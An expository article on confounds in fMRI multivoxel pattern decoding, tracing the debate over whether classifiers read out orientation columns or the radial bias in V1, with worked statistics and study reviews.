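# Confounds behind successful fMRI pattern decoding

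## What a pattern decoder measures

Pattern decoding, also called multivoxel or multivariate pattern analysis (MVPA), is a way of analysing brain scans, usually from functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI). A researcher trains a classifier, a program that sorts data into categories, to tell from a person's brain activity which picture the person saw, which rule they followed or which item they held in memory. When the classifier is right more often than chance, researchers commonly conclude that the brain region represents the thing they decoded. That conclusion can be wrong even when the accuracy is real, because the classifier uses any difference between the conditions that improves its accuracy, while the hypothesis usually concerns one difference in particular. A confound is any other difference that can support the classifier's success.

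### From blood oxygen to a pattern

An fMRI scanner measures neural activity indirectly, through changes in blood oxygen. When neurons in a patch of brain become more active, nearby vessels deliver more oxygenated blood than the tissue consumes, and the scanner registers the resulting change in the blood's magnetic properties. This blood-oxygenation-level-dependent (BOLD) signal rises and falls over seconds. *What has vision science taught us about functional MRI?* (Himmelberg, Gardner and Winawer, 2022) describes how researchers learned much of what they know about the signal by studying the visual system, where they could predict what the neurons would do. The signal adds up roughly linearly over time. Adding the response to a six-second stimulus to a copy of itself delayed by six seconds gives approximately the response to a twelve-second stimulus. The signal also blurs in space, so a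 narrow band of activity in primary visual cortex (V1), the first cortical area to receive visual input, appears about 3.5 mm wide.

Logothetis (2012), in *What We Can and What We Can't Do with fMRI*, argues from simultaneous fMRI and electrode recordings in monkeys that the BOLD signal reflects the input to a region and the processing inside it more than the impulses the region sends onward. In some cases the BOLD response stayed at full strength while the neurons near the electrode had stopped firing. Excitation and inhibition can also produce similar BOLD signals. So a region can in principle show a strong response, and even a decodable one, while sending little output to other regions.

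An fMRI image is divided into small volumes called voxels, typically 2 to 3 mm wide. Gardner and Merriam (2021), in *Population Models, Not Analyses, of Human Neuroscience Measurements*, estimate that a 2.5 mm voxel contains roughly 750,000 neurons. A voxel responds differently to different stimuli only if its neurons' preferences are unevenly mixed, because the preferences in an even mixture cancel out. Before decoding, the dominant methods smoothed the image and treated fine differences between voxels as noise. A decoder keeps each voxel's value separate, so on each trial fifty voxels give a list of fifty numbers, called the pattern.

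### Training and scoring a classifier

In *Multivariate pattern analysis and the search for neural representations*, Gessell, Geib and De Brigard divide pattern decoding into four stages. Suppose people in a scanner look at pictures of living and non-living things. The researcher chooses a set of voxels, assembles one pattern per picture and labels it "living" or "non-living", trains a classifier on some of the labelled patterns, and tests it on the rest.

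The most common classifier is a linear one. It multiplies each voxel's response by a weight, adds up the products and compares the sum with a threshold:

$$w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 + \dots + w_nx_n > c.$$

Above the threshold it answers "A", below it "B". Training means finding weights and a threshold that sort the training patterns well.

A two-voxel example shows why the combination matters. Voxel 1 responds with 10.5 units on average in condition A and 9.5 in condition B, and voxel 2 does the reverse. Both voxels share a fluctuation, perhaps from breathing, with a standard deviation of 2 units, and each has independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.5. If the fluctuation and noise are normally distributed, the best threshold on either voxel alone gives about 60% correct, because the shared fluctuation is large compared with the one-unit difference between conditions. Subtracting voxel 2 from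 voxel 1 removes the shared fluctuation and leaves a difference that averages +1 in A and −1 in B. A classifier with weights of +1 and −1 performs this subtraction and gets about 92% correct.

A large classifier weight does not necessarily mean that a voxel carries information about the stimulus. *Interpreting encoding and decoding models* (Kriegeskorte and Douglas, 2018) describes a case in which one of two voxels carries none. In the numbers above, that would mean voxel 2 averaging 10 units in both conditions. The best linear classifier would still give voxel 2 a negative weight almost as large as voxel 1's positive one, because voxel 2 measures the noise to subtract. Subtracting it would raise accuracy from 60% to 76%.

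A classifier has to be scored on patterns it wasn't trained on, because with at least as many voxels as trials, a linear classifier can generally find weights that sort its training trials perfectly even if the patterns are pure noise. Researchers therefore use cross-validation, in which they fit the classifier on part of the data, score it on the rest, and rotate until every part has served as the test. A run, which is one continuous stretch of scanning that lasts several minutes, is a natural choice for each part. With eight runs, researchers train the classifier on seven and test it on the remaining one, eight times over, and average the scores. They compare this average with the chance level, the accuracy expected if the patterns carry no information about the label, which is 50% for two equally frequent conditions.

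*Decoding Visual Spatial Attention Control* shows the procedure in current use, with one variation. Participants attended to the left or to the right. The analysis divided the trials at random into ten parts, without regard to runs, then trained on nine and tested on the tenth. It repeated this 25 times with new random divisions and compared the participants' average accuracies with 50%. Accuracy above 50% counted as a sign of attention-related signals in the region.

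### What above-chance accuracy establishes

Write $P_A$ and $P_B$ for the distributions of patterns under two equally frequent labels. Any trained classifier cuts the space of possible patterns in two. Call $R$ the part where it answers "A". Its expected accuracy on fresh, independent trials is

$$\tfrac12 P_A(R) + \tfrac12\bigl(1 - P_B(R)\bigr) = \tfrac12 + \tfrac12\bigl(P_A(R) - P_B(R)\bigr).$$

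If the two distributions are identical, the last bracket is zero whatever $R$ is, and no classifier can beat 50% except by luck. If accuracy reliably exceeds 50%, patterns fall in $R$ more often under A than under B, so we can infer that the distributions differ, but nothing more. Ramdas (2016) makes the same point from a statistical perspective in *Classification Accuracy as a Proxy for Two Sample Testing*, noting that anyone who checks a classifier against guessing is implicitly running a two-sample test, which assesses whether two sets of observations come from the same distribution. *Revisiting Classifier Two-Sample Tests* (2016) turns this into a general procedure. The analyst labels the two samples 0 and 1, shuffles and splits them, trains a classifier, and uses its test accuracy to judge whether the distributions differ.

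Failure to decode is much weaker evidence. *Better-Than-Chance Classification for Signal Detection* (Rosenblatt and Benjamini, 2016) found in simulations that decoding accuracy detected real differences less often than purpose-built multivariate statistics did. However, Ramdas showed theoretically that the loss of power is at most a constant factor in a simple Gaussian setting. Decoding can also fail for biological reasons. *Is neuroimaging measuring information in the brain?* (de-Wit, Alexander and colleagues, 2016) describes an experiment by Dubois and colleagues in an area where single neurons fired differently to different faces. Decoding from fMRI could not tell the faces apart, probably because neurons with different preferences were too evenly mixed.

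Successful decoding does not show which difference between the conditions the classifier used. Gessell and colleagues illustrate this with a hypothetical case. A neuroscientist decodes living from non-living things but dies before publishing. A colleague finds the scans and pictures without their labels, notices that the pictures show either small or large things, and decodes size with the same success. All the living things happened to be small and all the non-living things large, so both analyses divide the scans into the same two groups. Two real studies come close to this case. In 2001, Haxby and colleagues decoded categories such as faces, houses and bottles from ventral occipitotemporal cortex, on the underside of the brain. A decade later, Konkle and Oliva found that patterns on the same surface differed with the real-world size of the pictured object, even though all the pictures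 were the same size on the retina.

A single photograph of a cat and a single photograph of a dog produce different patterns in the retina, V1 and every later visual area, so decoding which one was shown reveals almost nothing about how any of these places codes animals. Using more pictures does not help if the same ones appear in both the training and test data, because a classifier with many weights can fit the particular pictures. Kriegeskorte and Douglas recommend testing on cats and dogs that were absent from training. Even success on new animals does not show whether the decoder used the shape of the ears or some other feature.

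Decoding accuracy also doesn't identify the spatial scale of the signal. An ordinary linear classifier receives the voxels as a list, without their positions, so shuffling them in the same way for training and test data leaves the accuracy unchanged. A difference that extends smoothly over centimetres of cortex can therefore give the same accuracy as small biases scattered across voxels. For this reason, Himmelberg and colleagues advise anyone who decodes successfully in a new paradigm to check for coarse-scale tuning.

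Successful decoding does not show that the brain uses the difference between the patterns. de-Wit and colleagues distinguish information available to the experimenter from information available to the rest of the cortex. A classifier may combine voxels from all of V1, whereas a neuron in the next visual area receives input from only a small part of it. de-Wit and colleagues also cite Williams and colleagues, who could decode a shape's category from several visual areas. The classifier's mistakes tended to coincide with the participant's only in the lateral occipital cortex, and were unrelated to behaviour in earlier visual cortex. This suggests that the earlier patterns go unused but does not prove it, because other areas may transform them before they affect a response.

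### The decoder's dictum

The claim that a region's activity predicts X is statistical, and above-chance accuracy on independent data establishes it. The claim that the region represents X is stronger. Under the definition Kriegeskorte and Douglas use, a pattern of activity represents something if its function is to convey that information to downstream regions, which use it to produce successful behaviour. Some neuroscientists use "represents" in a weaker sense, to mean that activity reliably varies with the stimulus, as tree rings vary with age. In that sense, representing X is nearly the same as predicting it, but the claim loses most of its interest. Readers who learn that a region "represents" faces will usually assume that the brain treats the activity as being about faces.

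Ritchie, Kaplan and Klein (2019) called the step from the statistical claim to the stronger one the "decoder's dictum". Gessell and colleagues summarize the dictum as the claim that successful decoding provides strong evidence about the information that patterns represent. Similar statements are easy to find. For instance, *Canonical template tracking* states that significant above-chance decoding informs researchers of the content of brain representations.

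Ritchie, Kaplan and Klein reject the dictum because the information a decoder uses may differ from the information the brain represents, even when decoding succeeds. *Inferential Pitfalls in Decoding Neural Representations* illustrates this with a simulated code that stored numbers in binary. The analysis could decode the numbers using features of their decimal form because the two number systems map onto each other systematically. An experimenter who relied on that success alone would have wrongly concluded that the system used a decimal code.

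One reason to keep the dictum as a rule of thumb is that if a linear decoder can separate two conditions using a weighted sum of responses, a downstream neuron with access to enough of the same activity could compute that sum too. Kriegeskorte and Douglas call such information "explicit". They regard decoding as a useful test for it and as some evidence for or against theories of what a region does, but they say it constrains mechanisms only weakly. On this reading, the dictum is defeasible, so successful decoding is evidence of representation until someone offers another explanation that would have led to the same success.

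How strongly successful decoding supports a hypothesized code depends on the rival explanations. If the classifier would have done equally well without the code, its success is no evidence for it, however high the accuracy. But success can be quite informative once a good experiment has ruled out the obvious rivals. In the earlier example, where the living things were also small, a third neuroscientist could show large animals and small artefacts to settle which property the classifier follows. Gessell and colleagues grant this, but reply that some further property could always coincide with the labels. They are right, but the same holds for nearly every inference from an experiment. The worry has force when someone can name the other property and show that it would let the classifier succeed.

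### Three sources of misleading success

Rival explanations for successful decoding fall into three groups. In the first, the classifier uses a real neural signal, but not the one in the hypothesis. For example, a classifier that seems to separate living from nonliving things may be using size, because the living things shown were smaller. Or it may be using a signal spread across a whole cortical map, when the hypothesis was about clusters of neurons too small for a voxel to resolve.

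In other cases something the participant does, or some feature of the task, varies with the label. One rule may be harder to follow and so take longer, or people may move their eyes differently. Suppose the two voxels in the earlier example are not selective for either condition, but condition A takes more effort, which raises both from 9.5 to 10.5 units. With the same noise as before, a classifier that averages the two voxels gets about 60% correct. On 200 independent test trials that is nearly three standard errors above chance, and a paper could report the result as a code for the rule. This group overlaps with the previous one, since effort changes the BOLD signal through neural activity. But here the difference originates in the participant's behaviour or in the task, so a researcher can often measure it.

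In both groups, $P_A$ and $P_B$ really do differ. Cross-validation offers no protection because the unwanted difference generalizes to the test data.

The remaining group consists of analysis errors that break the independence between the test trials and the training, so the formula no longer applies. Choosing voxels using the test data does this. Randomly splitting trials within runs can do so too, because patterns from neighbouring trials, or from the same run, may resemble each other more than independent trials would. This leakage can push accuracy above 50% even when the two distributions are identical.

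Whether a neural signal counts as a confound depends on the claim. Voxels in V1 tend to respond more strongly to edges that point toward the centre of gaze, which is called the radial bias. Gardner and Merriam describe how this bias follows the retinotopic map, in which neighbouring places in the visual field have neighbouring places in cortex. Voxels for places above and below the centre of gaze favour vertical edges, and voxels for places to its left and right favour horizontal ones. A classifier that relies on this bias is using neural information about orientation, so its success supports the claim that V1 activity varies with the orientation of a stimulus. The bias becomes a confound when the claim is that the classifier has read out orientation columns, clusters of neurons under a millimetre wide that prefer the same edge orientation, because the bias alone could produce the same accuracy.

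## The claim that voxels reveal orientation columns

Human orientation columns are about 0.7 to 0.8 mm wide, and a full set, covering every orientation once, spans about 2 mm of cortex. A 3 mm voxel therefore contains more than a full set, and the orientation preferences inside it should nearly cancel out, so researchers generally expected to learn nothing by comparing ordinary fMRI responses to different orientations. But in 2005, two groups reported in the same issue of *Nature Neuroscience* that a linear classifier could identify the orientation of a grating (a striped pattern) from 3 mm voxels.

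### The two experiments of 2005

In *Decoding the visual and subjective contents of the human brain* (2005), Kamitani and Tong showed four people gratings in eight orientations, 22.5° apart. The grating filled a ring around the centre of gaze and flashed twice a second for 16 seconds. The stripes shifted at random with every flash, so no spot on the screen was consistently brighter for one orientation than for another. Each person saw each orientation 20 to 24 times. Kamitani and Tong averaged each voxel's signal over the 16 seconds, took 400 voxels from V1 and its neighbour V2, and trained a classifier on all runs but one. On the remaining run, its root-mean-square error was 17.9°, 21.0°, 22.2° and 31.2° for the four participants. Guessing would give 52.8°. When the classifier was wrong, it usually chose a neighbouring orientation. When it had to choose between two gratings at right angles,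 it was almost always right.

Kamitani and Tong also ran several controls. A linear classifier given the gratings' pixels instead of voxels failed, because the stripes were randomly shifted and no weighted sum of pixel brightness could separate the orientations. It succeeded once the pixels had passed through simulated orientation filters resembling V1 neurons. To rule out eye movements, they showed independent gratings in the left and right halves of the visual field. Each hemisphere's voxels gave 96.1% accuracy for the grating on the opposite side, which that hemisphere processes, and 54.9% for the grating on its own side. An eye movement would have affected both hemispheres at once. In another experiment, participants looked at two overlapping gratings and attended to one of them. A classifier trained on single gratings identified the attended one on nearly 80% of trials.

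In *Predicting the orientation of invisible stimuli*, Haynes and Rees (2005) used gratings at only two orientations, tilted 45° to the left and to the right. They scanned four people and ranked 100 V1 voxels by how strongly each distinguished the two gratings in the training data. The best single voxel gave about 60% accuracy on a single brain image, and the best 20 to 50 together gave about 80%. The average response across all of V1 showed no difference between the orientations. In a second experiment, also with four people, the grating appeared for 17 ms at a time between much longer presentations of a bright mask. Participants guessed its orientation correctly 50.3% of the time, while the classifier reached about 57%. V1 activity apparently varied with an orientation that the participants could not report.

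### How small preferences add up

Both papers proposed that a voxel samples its columns unevenly. This is plausible because a voxel holds so few of them, only about 25 in a 2.5 mm voxel according to Gardner and Merriam. If a coin toss decided whether each column preferred orientation A or B, the typical surplus of one kind would be about √25 = 5 columns, or 20% of the total. If a coin toss decided the preference of each of the voxel's roughly 750,000 neurons instead, the surplus would be about 870 neurons, or 0.1%. Real columns follow each other in a fairly regular progression, which makes the surplus smaller than coin tosses would. However, the progression has irregularities, and the voxel grid falls across it arbitrarily.

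Boynton's commentary on the two papers, *Imaging orientation selectivity* (2005), illustrates the idea with an artificial 9 × 9 mm patch of columns divided into nine 3 mm voxels. Every voxel contained all the orientations, but in unequal proportions. Haynes and Rees ran a similar simulation with published measurements of monkey columns and also found that voxels should retain moderate preferences. They noted that in monkeys the preferred orientation sometimes stays the same for 1 to 2 mm along the cortex and elsewhere jumps abruptly.

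The classifier's part is to combine many weak preferences. Suppose that each of $n$ voxels responds differently to two orientations by $\delta$ standard deviations of its noise, and that the noise is normal and independent across voxels. Give each voxel a weight of +1 or −1 according to which orientation it prefers. In the weighted sum, the difference between the orientations grows to $n\delta$, while the standard deviation of the noise grows only to $\sqrt{n}$. The separation is therefore $\delta\sqrt{n}$, and with the threshold halfway between the two averages,

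$$\text{accuracy} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\delta\sqrt{n}}{2}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. For $\delta = 0.1$ a single voxel gives 52%, which is barely distinguishable from guessing. Four hundred such voxels give a separation of 0.1 × √400 = 2 and an accuracy of $\Phi(1)$, about 84%.

That is the accuracy of an ideal classifier, which knows every voxel's preference. A real classifier has to estimate the preferences from the training trials. With 22 trials per orientation, the error in each voxel's estimated difference has a standard deviation of about 0.30, three times the true difference, so the classifier gets many voxels' preferences wrong. If it weights each voxel by its estimated difference, its expected accuracy is only about 62%. For it to match the near-perfect accuracy that Kamitani and Tong found for gratings at right angles, the true differences would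 have to be about 0.3 standard deviations, which would give 98%. With only one such voxel, accuracy would be just 56%.

Real voxels are not independent either, because the BOLD signal blurs across neighbours. Haynes and Rees's results suggest how much this matters. Their best voxel gave 60% accuracy, which corresponds to a difference of about 0.5 standard deviations. Fifty independent voxels of that quality would give 96%, but accuracy levelled off at about 80%. Some of the shortfall must come from weaker preferences in the lower-ranked voxels. Still, an analysis has fewer independent measurements than voxels, so the individual preferences must be correspondingly larger to explain the accuracy.

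### Regular columns, irregular columns and blur

Boynton described the voxels' preferences as aliasing, in which a fine pattern sampled too coarsely appears as a coarser pattern. Photographs of a finely striped shirt can show broad false bands for the same reason. If columns repeat every 2 mm and voxels every 3 mm, successive voxels fall at different points in the cycle, and each could have a preference even if the columns were perfectly regular.

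Blur makes this very unlikely in fMRI. Both 2005 experiments used a magnetic field of 3 tesla, at which the BOLD signal's blur is about 3.5 mm. If the blur is Gaussian with that width at half height, a pattern that repeats every 2 mm keeps only about 0.002% of its strength before the voxels sample it, while one that repeats every 10 mm keeps about 65%. So the regular cycle of columns essentially disappears, but slow irregularities, such as a stretch of cortex with slightly more columns for one orientation, can survive.

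Kamitani and Tong's own simulation supported the same conclusion. They lined up 100,000 model columns under 100 voxels and shifted the voxels on every trial, by a quarter of a voxel on average, to imitate small head movements. When the preferred orientation advanced by a constant step from column to column, the classifier did poorly. When they added random variation to the steps, it performed about as well as it had on the brain data. Without the movement, the classifier could decode even the regular columns, but they considered this irrelevant to real scans because pulse and small head movements never stop entirely.

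The most thorough early test of the idea was a mathematical model by Chaimow and colleagues (2011), which covered every step from the columns to the classifier. They modelled ocular dominance columns, which prefer input from one eye and also repeat about every 2 mm. *The Effect of Spatial Smoothing on Representational Similarity* (2017) reports their conclusion that aliasing is practically impossible in fMRI. They thought irregularities probably contributed to decoding. But even with favourable settings, the model with 3.5 mm of blur predicted lower accuracy than experiments at 3 tesla had already achieved, which is a serious problem for the idea that uneven sampling fully explains the results. Either the blur was smaller than the measurements suggested or the classifiers had another source of information. Chaimow and colleagues suggested blood vessels and larger-scale organization as other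 sources.

### Blood vessels as an uneven sampler

In the models so far, the BOLD signal is a blurred copy of neural activity. But blood drains from the tissue through venules and then larger veins, and a vein may drain more columns of one preference than another. Kamitani and Tong had already written that an uneven supply of vessels could give a voxel a preference even if the columns were perfectly uniform.

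Kriegeskorte, Cusack and Bandettini developed the idea in 2010 with a simulation. MRC CBU's *Voxel + venules = multipronged sensor of fine-grained pattern information?*, a web page from the Cambridge brain research unit where the work originated, describes it. Using an anatomical drawing of the venules in a slice of human cortex, they simulated blood flowing in a straight line to the nearest venule at 0.5 mm per second, then along the venule at 5 mm per second. They asked which tissue would contribute to the signal of a 1 mm voxel at successive moments after a burst of neural activity. In the first tenth of a second, the voxel essentially sampled its own contents. By the ninth tenth of a second, it was sampling separate patches around it, whose size depended on the speed of the blood and the duration of the measurement rather than on the size of the voxel. Sampling such patches could give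 some columns more weight than others even where averaging over the whole voxel would not.

The simulation, described on the page as a toy, was two-dimensional and followed a single burst of activity. Kamitani and Tong averaged over 16-second trials, which would mix the patches from many successive moments, so the mechanism can explain their result only if the mixture remains uneven.

Gardner suggested in 2010 that the vessels might be organized around the columns. Columns with the same preference tend to be active together and so need oxygen at the same time. If vessels develop to meet that shared demand, a single vein might collect blood mostly from columns of one preference and carry a strong, selective signal over a distance that a 3 mm voxel can resolve. Shmuel and colleagues (2010) found some evidence for selective veins, though for eyes and not orientations, when they showed at 7 tesla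 that large blood vessels in V1 carried information about which eye had received the stimulus. *Local opposite orientation preferences in V1* (2017) draws on that finding to suggest that veins about the size of a voxel might produce fine-grained orientation preferences, either because their branches happen to sample the columns unevenly or because the vessels follow the columns.

Vascular explanations are harder to test than uneven voxel sampling alone, because they allow almost any spatial pattern, depending on each person's unmeasured blood vessels. *Decoding of columnar-level organization across cortical depth* (2026) mapped ocular dominance columns at 7 tesla with submillimetre voxels and found that some maps also contained larger clusters that may come from blood vessels.

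### What uneven sampling predicts

If preferences come from accidents in the layout of columns, neighbouring voxels should favour orientations in no particular order, and the arrangement should vary with the person and the position of the voxel grid. Moving the grid by 1 mm replaces a third of the tissue in each 3 mm voxel, so a preference that rests on a few surplus columns could weaken or reverse. Because people never lie in exactly the same position on two days, a decoder trained in one session should be less accurate in the next. However, Kamitani and Tong's decoders lost very little accuracy over more than a month. *Stimulus vignetting and orientation selectivity in human visual cortex* explains that a smaller voxel should have a stronger columnar preference because it adds together fewer different columns.

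The blur weakens the predictions about the grid, because a preference that comes from an irregularity several millimetres long changes little when the grid moves by one millimetre. Such a preference may also persist from one day to the next if the scans are well aligned. The predicted lack of order therefore best distinguishes uneven sampling from a large-scale map. Random irregularities in the columns should not follow the retinotopic map, whereas the radial bias does.

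Both groups looked for order in the voxels' orientation preferences and reported little. Kamitani and Tong coloured each voxel by the orientation for which the classifier gave it the largest weight, and the colours were scattered differently in each participant. This scatter is weaker evidence against order than it appears, because correlated noise or too little training data can scatter the weights even when the preferences are smoothly ordered.

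They also tested the radial bias more directly. They divided the voxels into 16 groups according to the direction from the centre of gaze that each voxel represented, and set each group's average response to the same value on every trial. The average error across participants rose only from 22.7° to 26.7°. This correction removes what the voxels in a group have in common. If the bias is proportionally stronger in some of them than in others, a classifier can still use the differences that remain. Haynes and Rees compared the parts of V1 where their gratings pointed toward the centre of gaze with the parts where they ran at right angles to that direction, and found no difference in preference. The two checks made a radial explanation less likely, but neither could exclude it.

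Three years later, Yacoub and colleagues (2008) imaged the columns directly, using a 7-tesla scanner to map orientation columns in human V1 with a spatial organization similar to that in monkeys. Pratte, Sy and colleagues (2015), in *Radial bias is not necessary for orientation decoding*, a paper from Tong's group, count this among several high-resolution studies that found orientation-selective signals at scales of a millimetre or less. The result confirms that the columns exist in people and that fMRI can detect them under demanding conditions. It does not show what a classifier uses when the voxels are 3 mm wide and the field is less than half as strong. The measurement has not become routine either, and Olman (2025), in *Orientation columns in V1 cannot be detected with fMRI at 0.6 mm*, could not repeat it at that resolution.

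### Why the claim mattered outside V1

If uneven sampling was the right explanation, researchers could study structures much smaller than a voxel without building a better scanner. Boynton pointed out that both groups had used ordinary 3-tesla methods, so every existing data set might already contain evidence about columns. He wondered whether the method would work in auditory and motor areas, and Kamitani and Tong suggested applying it to colour and motion. In *Decoding mental states from brain activity in humans* (2006), Haynes and Rees discussed extending decoding to covert attitudes and lie detection. By 2011, according to *Vascular contributions to pattern analysis*, uneven sampling was perhaps the most widely accepted explanation of why pattern analysis worked.

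The reasoning is much less secure outside V1. In V1, researchers already knew from electrode recordings and optical imaging in animals that orientation columns existed, and the open question was whether fMRI could detect them. Someone who decodes a rule from prefrontal cortex has no comparable map of "rule columns" to start from. Gardner and Merriam ask whether successfully decoding a feature would then imply that columns for it exist. It would not, even if the explanation were correct for V1, because a classifier can succeed without unevenly sampled columns. The inference relied on V1 as an example in which decoding was known to draw on columns, but in 2005 nobody had yet shown that it did.

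## Radial orientation preference across V1

In 2006, a year after the two decoding papers, Sasaki, Rajimehr and colleagues confirmed the radial bias throughout visual cortex in people and monkeys (*The radial bias*). Activity was at least 20% higher for radial stripes than for tangential ones, which run at right angles to a line from the centre of gaze. The researchers could shift activity from some quarters of the visual map to the others by changing only the orientation of a stimulus, not its place in the visual field.

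The preference may begin before signals reach the cortex. Freeman, Brouwer and colleagues, in *Orientation Decoding Depends on Maps, Not Columns* (2011), point to anatomical studies of the retina in macaques and people. Away from the centre of gaze, the cells that send signals to the brain have branches that stretch toward the centre. Other researchers have found radial preferences in the lateral geniculate nucleus, the relay between the eye and V1. A voxel with equal numbers of columns for each orientation could therefore prefer radial stripes if the columns for those stripes received stronger input.

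### How a position map reveals orientation

Let $\varphi$ be the direction, seen from the centre of gaze, of the place that a voxel represents, and let $\theta$ be the orientation of the stripes. Measure both anticlockwise from horizontal. A simple radial preference then has the form

$$r(\theta) = a + b\cos 2(\theta - \varphi).$$

The response peaks when the stripes point toward the centre of gaze. The 2 is there because an orientation repeats after 180°.

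Haynes and Rees used gratings at 45° and −45°. The responses of a voxel with this preference to the two gratings differ by $2b\sin 2\varphi$, which is positive in the upper right and lower left of the visual field and negative in the other two quarters. The differences cancel around a full ring, so the average response across V1 is the same for both gratings, as Haynes and Rees found. A classifier could still tell the gratings apart from two numbers, the average responses for each pair of opposite quarters.

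Two numbers are also enough for any larger set of orientations. If $n$ voxels represent places spread evenly around the ring, the constant $a$ cancels from the following weighted sums:

$$\sum_i r_i\cos 2\varphi_i = \frac{nb}{2}\cos 2\theta, \qquad \sum_i r_i\sin 2\varphi_i = \frac{nb}{2}\sin 2\theta.$$

Together the sums determine $\theta$. The classifier learns the weights from the training trials, so it doesn't need to be given each voxel's position. Noise in the sums usually shifts the estimate to a nearby orientation, so a radial map also predicts the near misses that Kamitani and Tong reported.

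### Mapping the preference

Freeman and colleagues measured each voxel's preference in three participants, all co-authors. A grating filled a ring between 4.5° and 9.5° from the centre of gaze and stepped through 16 orientations, 1.5 seconds each, completing a 180° cycle every 24 seconds. If a voxel prefers one orientation, its signal rises and falls once per cycle, and the phase, or timing within the cycle, gives the preferred orientation. This method, called phase encoding, concentrates the response at a single frequency, where it is easier to separate from noise. To cancel the lag of the BOLD signal behind the stimulus, they rotated the grating the other way in half the runs, reversed those runs in time and averaged them with the rest. Throughout each run, the participants did a demanding memory task with digits at the centre of gaze, which kept their attention away from the grating.

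In another session, two checkerboard wedges on opposite sides of the centre of gaze rotated around the same ring at the same speed. The phase of a voxel's response now gave the direction $\varphi$ of its place in the visual field. In 2 mm voxels, preferred orientation and preferred direction had a circular correlation (a correlation for angles) of 0.52 across the three people, and it ranged from 0.40 to 0.65 in individuals. The correlation was 0.78 among the half of the voxels with the clearest responses. One of the three people repeated the orientation experiment on another day, and their orientation preferences on the two days correlated at 0.69.

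A voxel's angular position in the visual field also predicted its responses to gratings in held-out runs about as well as its measured orientation preference did, with median correlations of 0.33 and 0.31 respectively. The comparison somewhat favours angular position, because the wedges used to measure it produced responses five times as large as the gratings did, which made the estimates less noisy. Even so, it is hard to see why orientation preferences would line up with the visual field at all if they came from chance irregularities in the columns.

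Several controls gave weaker versions of the same map. The correlation was 0.28 in two people who saw finer stripes like those of Kamitani and Tong, and 0.36 when the edges of the ring faded over 5°. However, a gradual edge still alters a grating's local content, an effect called vignetting. Eye tracking in one session found no relation between gaze and orientation. The map was unclear near the centre of gaze, perhaps because fMRI signals are noisier there.

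Freeman and colleagues suggest that neither group saw this orderly map in 2005 because seeing a map requires better data than decoding does. This is plausible because hundreds of voxels that are each barely better than guessing can together decode well, while a picture of their individual preferences would look random. When one participant saw gratings in random order instead of in a steady rotation, the correlation with the position map fell to 0.20 but remained statistically significant.

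### Is the map enough, and is it needed?

The classifier might not use the map even if the map exists, so Freeman and colleagues tested whether the map was sufficient for decoding and whether it was necessary.

For the sufficiency test, they grouped voxels by their angle around the center of the visual field, averaged the signals in each group and trained a classifier on the averages. Random surpluses of one kind of column should mostly cancel in a large average, whereas a radial preference remains because the voxels in a group share it. Accuracy stayed well above chance even with very few groups. The widest groups spanned 60°, which left three averages for the whole ring. When they grouped the voxels at random, accuracy fell to chance as the groups grew.

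This shows that the map can support decoding, but a classifier given all the voxels might still use columns as well. For the necessity test, they removed from each voxel's response to the gratings the part that its place in the visual field predicted. If $y$ is the voxel's signal over time and $x$ is a sinusoid with the stimulus's frequency and the phase found with the wedges, the remainder is

$$r = y - \frac{y\cdot x}{x\cdot x}\,x.$$

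The removal reduced the accuracy of a classifier choosing among the 16 orientations from 54% to 20%. Removing any sinusoid of the same frequency would take away some of the orientation signal, on average half its power if the phase is random. As a control, they instead removed sinusoids whose phases they had shuffled among the voxels. Accuracy then fell only to 43%, so most of the original loss came from removing the right phase for each voxel.

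The 20% accuracy is more than three times chance, which was one in 16, or 6.25%. Incomplete removal could explain this without another source of information, because the removal is only as good as the estimate of each voxel's direction. If that estimate is wrong by 10°, the phase is wrong by 20°, since a full cycle covers only 180° of the visual field. About 34% of the signal's amplitude (sin 20°) then remains. The error is the same in every run, so the classifier can learn from the remaining signal.

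Freeman and colleagues estimated the effect of such errors by applying the same removal to data in which position was the only thing to decode. Two participants returned for a second session with the wedges. The researchers added noise to the data until a classifier could identify the wedges' position about as accurately as it had identified orientation, and then removed each voxel's position signal using the phase from the earlier session. The remaining accuracy, called the retinotopy baseline, had to come from imperfect removal. The 20% for orientation fell within the baseline's range, and the researchers concluded that the map was necessary for decoding and that other sources contributed negligibly.

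"Necessary" is a strong word for this result, because the range came from two people and covered the middle 68% of the resampled accuracies. A modest contribution from another source could have gone undetected.

### What was wrong with the baseline

The comparison also assumes that a rotating wedge and a rotating grating produce signals of the same shape, so that removing a sinusoid leaves equally little of each signal. Pratte and colleagues showed that the two signals have different shapes.

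They first repeated the experiment with four people and 3 mm voxels, and got the same result. After they removed the radial component, accuracy was 26%, which was not significantly above the baseline in any participant. Responses to the grating followed a sinusoid closely, but responses to the wedge had a sharper peak, because a wedge with hard edges switches abruptly on and off at each place it passes. Such a signal contains harmonics, components at two, three or more times the basic frequency. A 45° wedge covers a given place for a quarter of each 180° cycle. In the resulting on-off signal, the second harmonic is 71% as large as the basic component and the third is 33% as large. The slow BOLD response weakens the harmonics but does not remove them.

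The harmonics also depend on the wedge's position, and the removal step left them in the data. The classifier could therefore still decode position from a part of the signal that was nearly absent from the responses to gratings. This made the baseline too high, so the comparison could miss orientation information from other sources.

When Pratte and colleagues also removed the second and third harmonics from the wedge data, the baseline fell, and orientation accuracy was clearly above it in three of the four people. This correction may make the baseline slightly too low. They removed the harmonics only from the wedge data, so if the radial preference is a little sharper than a sinusoid, some of it would remain in the orientation data but not in the baseline. A second experiment avoided this problem by using a wedge with gradually fading sides, which produces weaker harmonics, and otherwise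 kept the original analysis. Orientation accuracy again exceeded the baseline.

They also questioned the speed of the rotation. A voxel that samples columns unevenly may prefer two or three separate orientations. With a 24-second cycle, its response would have to rise and fall every 12 or 8 seconds, and the BOLD signal smooths out much of such rapid variation. The smoothing barely affects the single broad peak that the radial bias predicts, so the fast design tends to hide orientation signals other than the radial bias. When they slowed the cycle to 72 seconds and kept the hard-edged wedge, orientation accuracy again rose above the baseline. This result is more impressive because slow rotation also preserves the wedge's harmonics, which should make the baseline harder to beat.

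In a further experiment without rotation, four people saw each grating for a 16-second block, and Pratte and colleagues fitted curves with one, two or three peaks to every voxel's responses. After a penalty for added complexity, single-peaked curves best fit about a third of V1 voxels, and curves with more peaks best fit most of the others. On held-out runs, the two-peak model predicted responses better than a simple one-peak model for 95% of voxels.

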